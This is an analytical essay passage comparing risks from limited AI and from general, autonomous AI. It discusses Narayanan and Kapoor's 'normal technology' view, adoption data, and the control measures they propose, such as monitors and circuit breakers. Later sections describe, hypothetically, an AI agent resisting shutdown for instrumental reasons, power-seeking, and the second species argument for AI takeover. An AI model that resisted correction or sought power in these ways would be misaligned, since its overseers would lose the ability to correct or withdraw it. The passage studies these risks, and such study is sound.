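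These versions of the argument don't apply equally well to limited AI. A system that could do most of the labour in a vast secret project would be close to transformative, and so might one that greatly accelerated science in general. Karnofsky, whom AI Impacts quote in support, called the potential damage nearly limitless if transformative AI accelerated a powerful enough technology. The argument about wider access applies better to limited AI, because a model that invented nothing could still explain an existing technique to people who wouldn't otherwise understand it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2023 that AI would "greatly widen the set of people who can wreak havoc".

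There are good counterarguments. If AI supplies more intellectual labour of every kind, it should also speed up vaccines, detection and other defences. Many technologies accelerate science, and it isn't obvious that AI is worse than the rest. AI Impacts add that people may develop a catastrophic technology and never use it, and that a technology capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon. One reader of their list dismissed the last objection as too weak because programs that predict protein structures already exist, but those programs show that AI can be useful in biology, not that anyone can make a plague that kills everybody.

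The main weakness of the argument is that it shows limited AI makes a catastrophe more likely, but not by how much. The increase could be trivial or enormous. There is now some direct evidence on biological and cyber weapons, and the weight given to the access premise in those cases has to depend on it.

### AI as a risk factor

In all of these arguments, the harm comes from a weapon or a powerful tool. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) looks instead at what ordinary AI does to society. The paper takes the term "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. It means a situation that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes humanity less able to respond to one, though it may not be an existential risk itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but could push governments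 into using nuclear weapons or developing worse weapons.

Their model links existing uses of AI to familiar dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The links run through relations between states, companies and citizens, through cybersecurity, and through the way people get information. One of the pathways begins with social media and ends with a deadlier pandemic:

1. A company trains a recommender system, the program that chooses what each user sees, to maximise the time people spend on its site.
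2. Angry and emotional posts hold people's attention, so the system shows more of them. It also shows people material that fits their existing preferences.
3. Users become more polarised, which helps misinformation to spread, and the misinformation polarises them further. Outsiders can exploit this. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used features of Facebook's feed to assemble large groups of like-minded users, whom it gradually made more receptive to disinformation.
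4. When a dangerous disease appears, fewer people trust the authorities enough to quarantine, wear masks or accept a vaccine. Politicians from opposing parties also find it harder to agree on a response.
5. The disease spreads further and kills more people than it otherwise would have.

No step requires a general or autonomous system, or anyone who wants to cause a pandemic. The recommender works as the company designed it to. Except for the deliberate disinformation in the third step, the harm is structural in the sense Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe.

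Each step weakens the argument by adding uncertainty. Misinformation about COVID-19 and vaccines circulated on social media, but it's much harder to say how much of it the recommenders caused, or how many deaths followed. The last step, from a worse pandemic to an existential one, has no precedent. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call the pathways a hypothesis and put no numbers on them. Even if they are right, AI might add only a little to the risk that would exist without it, though that addition would still be well worth preventing.

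They tentatively rank AI's effect on relations between states as the most important, because it affects five of the six sources of risk they consider. For instance, an AI arms race could increase tension between nuclear powers and make a first strike more likely. They acknowledge that counting links is speculative, since one strong link could matter more than several weak ones. They also mostly leave out AI's benefits, so the model describes gross rather than net harm.

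### Ngo's survey of risks without agents

In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021), AI researcher Richard Ngo asks what there is to worry about besides autonomous AI taking control, which he sets aside because he had already written about it at length. He calls the result very speculative. It is useful partly because he tries to separate the harms that could threaten humanity's long-term future from those that governments and companies will probably deal with.

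He puts addiction in the second group. AI already makes some social media more addictive, but even if an application became as addictive as heroin, many people might avoid it, just as plenty avoid heroin because they know what it does. He expects similar knowledge about AI to spread, along with tools such as website blockers. The result might be a large public health problem but not a catastrophe.

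Manipulation worries Ngo more. A narrow system might be very good at playing on people's emotions even if it couldn't win a general argument with them. He distinguishes targeted "mind-hacking", such as an interest group manipulating a politician, from propaganda aimed at the public. He expects elites to act quickly against mind-hacking because they would be its most valuable targets, and he thinks protective tools could become as common as spam filters, though perhaps less effective. Propaganda would probably affect each person less, but it would be harder to suppress and could help a totalitarian movement take power.

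Ngo is also fairly relaxed about centralised services. If a single AI system ran the electricity grid or much of the internet, one bug or virus could cause havoc, possibly worldwide. He thinks normal mechanisms will handle this because the problem is predictable and people already distrust AI. One reader replied that somebody might deliberately use narrow AI to manipulate a service such as the stock market, and pointed to the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators introduced new rules, but these didn't protect investors from another flash crash in August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds (baskets of investments traded like shares) diverged from the value of what the funds held.

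The reader, who claimed no expertise in finance, is right that a predictable problem can recur even after regulators have tried to fix it. But the markets recovered both times, so the crashes are better evidence that automated systems are fragile than that their failure would be catastrophic. A long failure of the electricity grid would be far more dangerous than a brief market crash, because many people could not survive for months without power.

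Ngo first included in his post a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which society slowly loses its ability to steer the future as automated systems pursue easily measured goals. He removed it from one version after Christiano said that he had not been writing about narrow or non-agentic AI. In the discussion, Ngo gave Facebook's newsfeed as an example of a system that weakly steers the future towards polarisation without being an agent. Christiano thought it did so only in the way a toaster steers the world towards more toast. A better newsfeed will not necessarily make people more polarised, because polarisation is a side effect of what it does.

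Christiano's comparison also bears on the risk-factor model. It undermines the idea that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's pathways must become more dangerous as AI improves, but it doesn't refute them, because side effects can still kill people, as air pollution does. To support that idea, someone would have to show why the side effect grows with the ability, or find people who want the side effect and use better AI to produce it.

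Ngo ends with four questions for anyone who studies these risks: what makes global totalitarianism more likely, what makes conflict between great powers more likely, what makes the misuse of AI more likely or more harmful, and what might happen to AI systems, or to digital copies of human minds, that matter morally in their own right. The first three are about what people and governments do to one another, and AI matters to them only so far as it changes what people and governments can do or want to do. The fourth would widen the comparison of harms, because companies might exploit systems that can suffer, and do so on the scale of factory farming, and no count of human deaths would include that suffering. Ngo doesn't know how anyone could tell which systems are conscious.

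## The case that institutions bound what limited AI can do

If AI matters only so far as it changes what people and governments do, the institutions they work through may limit the harm it causes. The best-known defence of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they expect its economic and social effects to take decades and people to stay in control of it, because both depend on products, habits, laws and organisations that a better model doesn't change.

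Narayanan and Kapoor mean their argument to cover AI far more advanced than today's, so if it works at all, it should work for limited AI. They leave one large gap, military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis than they could give it. Other writers make the military case, using different evidence.

### Why AI's effects lag behind its abilities

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from laboratory to society into stages, each with its own causes of delay. Invention produces a new AI method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require new laws and changes in how firms are organised. Narayanan's slides on the essay use software as an example. A language model comes first, then an AI code editor,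 then individuals who make simple apps with it, and eventually "extreme personalization".

Products lag behind methods because a model that usually works may not work reliably enough to sell. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, which it could do because losing a game does no harm. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data and the data improved the driving, but it took them over two decades because they couldn't put unsafe cars in traffic. Developers may also have to learn each industry's practices separately, because much of what workers know is unwritten. Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper that measures the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

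Organizations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are serious. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as estimating how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that testers miss. Epic, a medical records company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting the illness from the treatment.

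Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change. Electricity barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line, and they also had to change how they hired and trained workers. Some organisations never make such changes. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), points out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost.

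*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of the essay, accepts much of this but argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. A change could take fifty years and still be unlike anything before it. This is a good objection to the word "normal", but a weaker one to the claim about harm, since a slow change gives people time to notice problems and respond.

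### Capability and power

The claim about control depends on distinguishing capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to modify its environment. A very capable system might acquire power, and a very powerful system might escape human control. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent capable systems from acquiring power, so they try to make sure that even a powerful system would act in people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous power.

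They think this is feasible because people also become more powerful as their tools improve. Humans today differ little biologically from their prehistoric ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. On this view, AI should be compared with people who use AI. Machines beat human-AI teams at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, but few real-world tasks do. Where speed does matter, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and keep people in charge of the rest.

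Keeping control doesn't mean that a person must approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such approval usually turns into rubber-stamping, or else makes a firm so slow that less careful competitors beat it. They prefer methods that other engineers already use:

- Auditors test a system before deployment and at intervals afterwards, and monitors alert people when it behaves unexpectedly.
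- Circuit breakers stop the system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.
- The rule of "least privilege" gives a system access only to what it needs for its task.
- Designers make its actions reversible wherever they can.

They expect companies to do most of this out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. In their main example, self-driving cars, Waymo had the most cautious reputation and the best safety record, and it did better than its competitors. Cruise lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They apply the same reasoning to the paperclip thought experiment. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to hurry, its owners would shut it down long before it could run a factory.

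Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contains a counterexample. The recommender systems behind social media are narrow AI, and they reached billions of people without much testing for social harm. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that market forces arguably failed here and that regulators were slow. They argue that this happened because the harm is harder to trace to its cause than the harm from a car crash, which everyone can see, while researchers still dispute what social media does to its users. If they are right, institutions will be good at containing AI harms that are visible and easy to trace, but bad at containing those that are diffuse or slow to appear.

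*AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects to the comparison itself, because AI can never surpass "people using AI" if we credit every improvement in AI to the people. The former world chess champion Garry Kasparov argued until at least 2017 that a human with a computer could beat the best computer, but the human had stopped adding anything by about 2013. Machines also pull ahead for reasons other than speed. The critique says that people had plateaued at about 40% accuracy in predicting protein structures, and AlphaFold reached about 90%.

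Narayanan and Kapoor made two falsifiable predictions. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance limits performance in these areas and people are already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level, since better methods have often produced better forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that the limit isn't fixed, since better polls improve forecasts, and that experts with fairly simple tools can get nearly all the accuracy the data allow. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that events have falsified these predictions or soon will. The persuasion prediction is hard to test, because an experimenter can ask people to give up a small bonus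 but can't ethically talk them into ruining themselves.

The outcome of this dispute hardly matters for limited AI, because a narrow system has only the power people give it. Even a mediocre targeting program has a great deal of power if someone connects it to a missile. The distinction between capability and power places the danger in human decisions, but it doesn't guarantee that people will make those decisions carefully.

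### Does greater intelligence win in the long run?

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They grant that AI will process information far better than people, and may surpass people at hacking, software engineering and parts of science. But they doubt that this will help it much with long-term strategy, such as running a country or a company for a decade.

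Barak and Edelman expect a superior mind's advantage to be greatest over medium time horizons and to shrink towards nothing over longer ones, because the future becomes unpredictable. Similarly, a powerful computer model forecasts tomorrow's weather much better than a rule of thumb can, but for a date months away it does no better than the seasonal average, because small uncertainties grow until they overwhelm the forecast.

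Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests as evidence that leadership depends on things other than raw cognitive skill. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above it and earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman reason that if raw cognitive skill decided who led well, the leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

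They also give the technical reason that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, gets harder as the reward gets further away. Suppose each step carries a 5% risk of a dead end and the reward comes only on completion. The chance of reaching the reward is then about 60% for 10 steps and 0.6% for 100. A chess program can get round this by replaying the same position millions of times, which is impossible with a war or a merger.

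So they think the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people who have AI tools that work on short tasks. They imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and another run entirely by AI, and they don't expect the AI-run firm to have an insurmountable advantage.

The argument about unpredictability is persuasive, but the evidence from Sweden is weak. It compares people within the ordinary human range, and boards choose executives for many qualities besides test scores, so it supports few conclusions about a mind far outside that range. One commenter on the essay objected that AI would need to find only one long-term strategy that people couldn't match. Parts of the essay are also out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote it when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and their claim that reinforcement learning had very limited success outside games and other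 simple settings is no longer true.

More importantly, they set aside harm that people do with AI, and their reasoning makes such harm look more likely. The short-term systems they expect to be most useful are limited AI, which would be as useful to an attacker as to anyone else. Long-range unpredictability makes it harder for a government to stay in power for thirty years, but it does little to protect victims of attacks that don't need such foresight, such as shutting down a hospital's computers.

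### What the data on adoption show

Software is the best place to test the claim about slow effects, since programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared their later output. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

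| Stage of production | Output after adopting AI (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The effect shrinks at every stage because people still have to review, test and release what the AI writes. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort that follows it at 0.25. At an elasticity of zero, the two would have to be used in fixed proportions, and the higher the elasticity, the more easily one can replace the other. Suppose that a stage depends equally on code and human effort, and that each starts at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3). If AI supplied unlimited code and human effort stayed the same, output would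 rise from 1 to only about 1.26.

They also found that new apps have multiplied in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release hasn't risen in any of them. Either the additional apps are poor or people are taking time to find them, and the data can't show which.

The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly. Eastwood adds in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) that the figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't release software directly. That makes the fall from 2.8 to 1.3 a slightly unfair comparison. But the pattern also holds for agents that work alongside the programmer, which raised lines of code by 741% and releases by only 20%.

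Other evidence shows AI spreading much faster than its effects. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI writes 29% of the Python functions (small blocks of code) that American programmers produce. According to the summary published with the study's data, this raised code contributions by just 3.6%.

Outside software, how far AI has spread depends on what we count. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, but that total counts someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who works with AI all day. According to the US Census Bureau, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, but this doesn't measure how much work AI does in those firms. Narayanan and Kapoor care most about intensity of use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative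 AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They summarize this distinction in their guide as "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT began to offer models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

### Do the boldest adopters set the pace?

The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor should have looked at adoption by individuals rather than by institutions. A hospital that buys a prediction tool holds meetings, pays a supplier and trains its staff, while its doctors open ChatGPT on their own. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. A general chatbot needs no installation and can be used in almost any job, so individuals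 can adopt it without asking their employer, and they often do so against company policy.

Careless companies can also move quickly. In 2025 an update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post graphic abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, and after it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. This is evidence against the idea that the market punishes badly controlled AI, at least where the embarrassment does the company little harm.

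The AI Futures Project thinks the average adopter is irrelevant, because the adopters that matter in its forecast are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models for research. In one survey, 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department has signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

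Narayanan and Kapoor have answered only in part, because they believe the two sides mostly talk past each other. In their guide, they argue that the figures for professionals combine trivial uses with serious ones. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They add that malpractice law and professional codes deter doctors from handing decisions over to a chatbot. The gap between 12% and 76% is too wide for both figures to describe the same behaviour, and "clinical decisions" may cover anything from checking a dose to choosing a treatment. But neither figure bears on the claim about governments and armed forces, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't answer in the guide.

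The two camps disagree less about limited AI than this exchange suggests. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is a joint statement written with three of the *AI 2027* authors. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect AI to spread gradually and work mainly as a tool. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* camp adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier.

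The joint statement is useful evidence because its signatories disagree about so much else, but some of its forecasts already look doubtful. The signatories expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that an OpenAI model has since disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so this may be a special case. The signatories also agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, which suggests they don't think gradual adoption is enough protection.

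### Slow benefits and limited harms

The claim that institutions slow AI's benefits is different from the claim that they limit its harms, though people often confuse the two. Narayanan and Kapoor treat both benefits and harms as results of deployment, but they write in their guide that their economic and safety arguments overlap little, and that a reader can consistently accept one without the other. The data on adoption support the economic argument. Whether they also support the safety argument depends on which of the delays would hold up someone who wants to do harm.

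Regulation and liability mostly would not stop criminals from using AI. A hospital waits for approval and worries about lawsuits, whereas a criminal is breaking the law anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that malicious people can ignore licensing requirements. Reliability also matters less to many criminals. No hospital would buy a tool that failed 99.99% of the time, but a fraudster who sent a million messages with that failure rate would still find a hundred victims. A gang of five can also adopt a new tool without redesigning a factory or retraining a workforce.

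Attackers do face other obstacles. Unwritten knowledge is as hard for them to acquire as for anyone else, and some weapons require materials and laboratory skill that no chatbot can supply. Large operations need many people. The weak-link pattern that Demirer and colleagues found for software may also hold for some crimes. If AI makes planning easy but a later step stays hard, the number of successful attacks will rise much less than the number of plans. The pattern won't hold where AI performs every step or where the remaining steps are easy.

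A reckless state doesn't need regulators' approval because it controls them, and it can accept failures that would bankrupt a company. But unlike a criminal, it depends on large organisations, which are slow to change for the same reasons that factories were. So it may adopt AI recklessly and still use it poorly for years, though poor use of a dangerous tool can itself kill people.

Institutions can also be the source of the harm. The Dutch tax authority was using AI as an ordinary part of government when it falsely accused people of fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if AI is normal technology, mass surveillance, inequality, concentrated power and support for authoritarian rule become far more important than sudden catastrophes. They think these harms are unlikely to be existential. But even if they are right that people will stay in control of AI, that won't prevent these harms, because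 the people in control are the ones causing them.

### Resilience as the defence

Institutions can't stop every attacker from getting AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor want them to focus on resilience. That means making harm less likely when a dangerous ability spreads and limiting the damage when harm occurs.

Some researchers doubt that developers can make a model safe against misuse, because the model often can't tell what its work is for. A phishing attack, in which a fraudster tricks someone into revealing a password, might involve reading social media profiles and writing a friendly email, which marketing firms also do. Only the attacker knows that these tasks are part of a fraud. The best defences therefore act after the model has done its work: spam filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and trained staff. AI can strengthen such defences. Google, for instance, has added language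 models to the tools it uses to search open-source software for flaws.

For similar reasons, they oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly draconian. Nonproliferation would also leave everyone dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses. Computer worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows and shared its weaknesses.

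Narayanan and Kapoor also reject calculations of expected harm, because they think nothing in the past is similar enough to AI catastrophe to supply the probabilities. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They favor resilience partly because most of its measures, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, are worth having whatever the risk turns out to be. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't count as speculative, and that in early 2020 many people dismissed warnings of a COVID pandemic because they still rested on unproven assumptions. The reply is fair, but Narayanan and Kapoor apply the label to misalignment, not misuse. They accept that the danger from bioweapons is real, and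 argue that restricting access to materials and equipment would work against bioterrorists whether or not they use AI.

Resilience is limited as a defence because the defenders are institutions, which face all the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A single attacker can use a new tool on the day it appears, while the defence may require thousands of cautious organisations to buy software, train people and change their routines. AI may help to find a flaw in a widely used program before criminals do, but the repair protects only those who install it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem. They want governments to give defenders incentives to adopt AI, and they repeat the complaint that governments massively underinvest in preventing pandemics. Resilience should work best where a few organisations can protect everybody, as email providers do when they filter spam, and worst where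 every hospital, water company and town council has to protect itself.

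## The case that the greatest danger needs generality and autonomy

Some people take a position between the two described so far. They agree that limited AI can do serious harm, but think the worst outcomes, above all a permanent loss of human control, require a system that is highly intelligent, general and autonomous at the same time. Their view is based on the possibility that an AI system might itself try to get past the defences against it. Spam filters, access controls and monitoring are designed to stop people who use AI, and would be much less reliable against such a system.

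### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Aguirre (2025) takes this position in *Keep the Future Human*. He defines AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He considered this combination unique to humans when he wrote, and he thinks it would let a machine replace a worker outright instead of helping one. He wants governments to cap the computing power used for AI so that nobody builds a system with all three properties at or above the level of top human experts. Companies could still build "Tool AI", which avoids the full combination and stays under human control.

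The table places some familiar systems in his scheme. The first three examples come from Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, where the chatbot appears as "a small language model". The last two rows apply his definitions to other systems.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bidding bot | High | Low | Low |
| Small chatbot | Low | High | Low |
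| AlphaGo | High, but only within Go | Low | High |
| Leading chatbot without tools | Low | High | High |
| Coding agent | Fairly high | Fairly high | High at some tasks |

Aguirre counts AlphaGo among the least worrying systems because it is narrow and easy to control. But it also chooses its own moves, which arguably gives it two of the three properties, and he says that systems with two carry more risk. AlphaGo is harmless because its choices affect only the game. A narrow system that chose targets for missiles would have the same two properties and be far more dangerous, so the number of properties is a poor guide to danger unless we also consider what the system can affect.

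Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous. He compares a chainsaw, which can kill but mostly because of how people handle it, with a pet tiger, which is dangerous even to a careful owner. Someone who wants a new chemical weapon today, he writes, has to find and pay chemists who are willing to break the law, and a capable, obedient AI could take their place. If a company releases a powerful model for anyone to modify, users can probably remove its safeguards. He also expects more effective scams, and AI-generated entertainment designed to be compulsive for one particular person.

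He still thinks decent institutions could probably manage these risks, provided the tools stay about as powerful as the leading systems of early 2025.

### Why an agent might resist correction

*The AI Risk Spectrum* separates tools from agents by what people ask of them. A tool carries out an instruction such as "send this email". An agent pursues an outcome such as "increase customer satisfaction" and works out the steps itself. An agent needn't want anything in the way a person does. A chess program counts as an agent in this sense because it keeps working toward checkmate whatever its opponent does.

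Such persistence is harmless on a chessboard. But suppose a much more capable system has the job of raising a factory's output, and the manager decides to switch it off. If the system predicts that the factory would produce less without it, plans in which it stays on will score higher, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call self-preservation an instrumental goal, meaning a subgoal that helps with the main one, and they expect both it and power-seeking to emerge from almost any starting goal.

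The starting goal can also be wrong. Developers may specify it badly, since nobody can list in advance everything a system must not do. Or the system may learn a goal that produces good behaviour in training but different behaviour later, in which case tests before release won't reveal the problem.

A chatbot that explains how to make a poison is dangerous, but it won't try to stop its developer from withdrawing it. A capable agent might, and this is the main way it is said to differ in kind from a tool. People can correct their mistakes with a tool by changing or withdrawing it, but an agent that resists could prevent that.

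Bengio and colleagues propose to reduce the danger by restricting a system's knowledge to one field, limiting the actions open to it, or letting it plan only a short way ahead. Each restriction removes something the system would need to resist people successfully, much as a system that fails any of Carlsmith's three conditions is less able to seek power. Their own design, Scientist AI, would have no goals. It would explain observations and estimate probabilities, and people could use it to check what an agent proposes to do. This design would remove the danger of resistance, but a malicious scientist could still misuse its answers unless its developers restricted them.

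### The second species argument

The best-known argument for treating such systems as a special danger compares them to a new species. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, defends a version of it that makes four claims:

1. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
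4. As a result, they will gain control of humanity's future.

He argues only that all this has a significant chance of happening without a concerted effort to prevent it. He expects the second claim to hold because many kinds of training reward goal-directed behaviour and goals a system learns on small tasks may grow in scope. He supports the third by pointing out that human desires are complicated and that developers have inadequate means of shaping an AI's goals.

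The comparison with other species is meant to support the fourth. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, and on this view they can because they are cleverer. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes Bostrom, who asks why the chimpanzees haven't flicked humanity's off switch. He answers that people anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would do this better than people do.

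AI Impacts also lists counterarguments. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any obvious way. Calculators are better than people at arithmetic but have no power over them, so the argument needs to specify which abilities matter. The most interesting counterargument is that humans may owe their dominance less to individual brains than to culture, which lets them store knowledge and pass it on. This fits the institutional view, because even a brilliant machine would then need something like an organisation behind it. But it isn't very reassuring, because language models learn from the written record of human culture, and a developer can copy what one system has learned to a million others.

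Another objection is that species don't always compete. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points to mutualism, in which each species benefits the other. People and AI systems might live together on similar terms, at least for as long as people had something to offer. But it's hard to see what people could offer once machines could do all human work more cheaply, unless the machines happened to value human company or welfare.

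Carlsmith likes the argument as a quick explanation of AI risk but admits that it is "very far from airtight logic". It is more persuasive if it claims only that a system fitting Ngo's first three claims would be more dangerous than any tool if someone built it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still expect people to keep such a system from acquiring power.

The argument also covers only one route to the worst outcomes. It explains why an AI takeover would require generality and autonomy, but it doesn't rule out equally severe catastrophes that people might cause by directing limited AI.

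### Why automating labour could bring many problems together

*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that transformative AI might be worse than limited AI even if it obeyed its owners perfectly, because it would change so much at once. Cash machines took over one part of a bank teller's job, and tellers moved to other tasks. A system that could also run the bank's computers, advise its customers and help set its strategy might leave the bank with no reason to employ people. The same system could do equivalent work in laboratories, consultancies and governments.

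Its owners could then copy it to create a workforce of thousands to hundreds of millions, according to estimates collected by 80,000 Hours. If the copies also did AI research, each generation could help build a better one. Some researchers think a century of progress might then happen in a decade.

Several severe problems would arise during that decade. AI agents might have goals of their own. A small group with a loyal AI workforce would no longer depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Dangerous weapons could become easier to make, and people might create a large population of digital beings whose welfare mattered. All this might lead to war between great powers.

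These problems could make one another worse. An AI system that had the goal of disempowering people could do so more easily if firms had already put AI in charge of important parts of the economy. Malicious people would be more dangerous if automated research produced new weapons faster than new defences. Governments would have to deal with all these problems at once, and they are slow to deal with even one. 80,000 Hours notes that about 50 years passed between the first scientific warnings about global warming and the Paris Agreement.

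80,000 Hours accepts that limited AI could cause some of these problems individually. An AI useful only for launching cyberattacks could still shift the global balance of power. But a government facing only one such problem can give it more attention, and the rest of society is still working normally.

This difference depends on speed. 80,000 Hours concedes that shortages of computing power, physical tasks that resist automation, or slow legal and political processes could delay everything. Demirer and colleagues found a similar delay in software, where AI greatly increased the amount of code but not the number of releases. If automation spreads as unevenly across the economy, its problems may arrive one at a time, and transformative AI will look more like a long series of limited systems.

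### Why some funders and advisers put transformative AI first

Open Philanthropy was making the risks of advanced AI a major priority when Karnofsky wrote his definition in 2016. 80,000 Hours now ranks these risks as the world's most pressing problem because they could lead to extinction, people can do something about them, and few are trying. It estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important of these risks, about as many as work for a single conservation charity, the Nature Conservancy. It thinks society should prepare even if the chance that AI will rapidly transform the world is only 10%.

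The ranking relies on expected harm, which can be estimated from forecasts. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. With a population of 8 billion, those figures imply about 30 million and 240 million expected deaths, or roughly 0.4 million and 3 million a year. Both annual figures are below the ten million or so people that existing technology kills each year, and only the second exceeds the toll of road traffic. The case for putting AI first is much stronger for someone who counts the future generations that extinction would prevent. It is also stronger if the estimates are too low, and 80,000 Hours thinks that progress since 2022 would probably lead both groups to raise theirs.

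One objection is that this ranking neglects harms happening now or coming sooner. 80,000 Hours lists some of them: chatbots that have encouraged dependent teenagers to kill themselves, sexualised images of children, racist and sexist bias, and deepfake videos that trick employees into transferring money. It replies that plenty of people should work on these harms, but that the dangers will grow as AI improves, and later ones could threaten everybody. It also argues that there often isn't much of a trade-off between working on current harms and working on future ones. Research into why a model behaves as it does might stop future systems from seizing power and current ones from exploiting vulnerable users.

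This reply works better for some harms than for others. Making a chatbot follow its developer's intentions may protect a teenager who talks to it, but it doesn't help people whose government uses AI to watch them, because that system already does what its owner wants. The reply also doesn't settle what to do if limited AI could cause a catastrophe before transformative AI exists. 80,000 Hours doesn't deny that possibility, and says it could be reason enough to work on AI risk even for people who doubt that AGI is coming.

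### How general and autonomous current systems are

The middle position is most useful if we can tell limited systems from dangerous ones. This looked easy in 2024. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described broad expert agreement that no known general-purpose system posed a significant risk of loss of control, because their capabilities were too limited. In early 2025, Aguirre still described most of them as unable to carry out complex plans that required accuracy.

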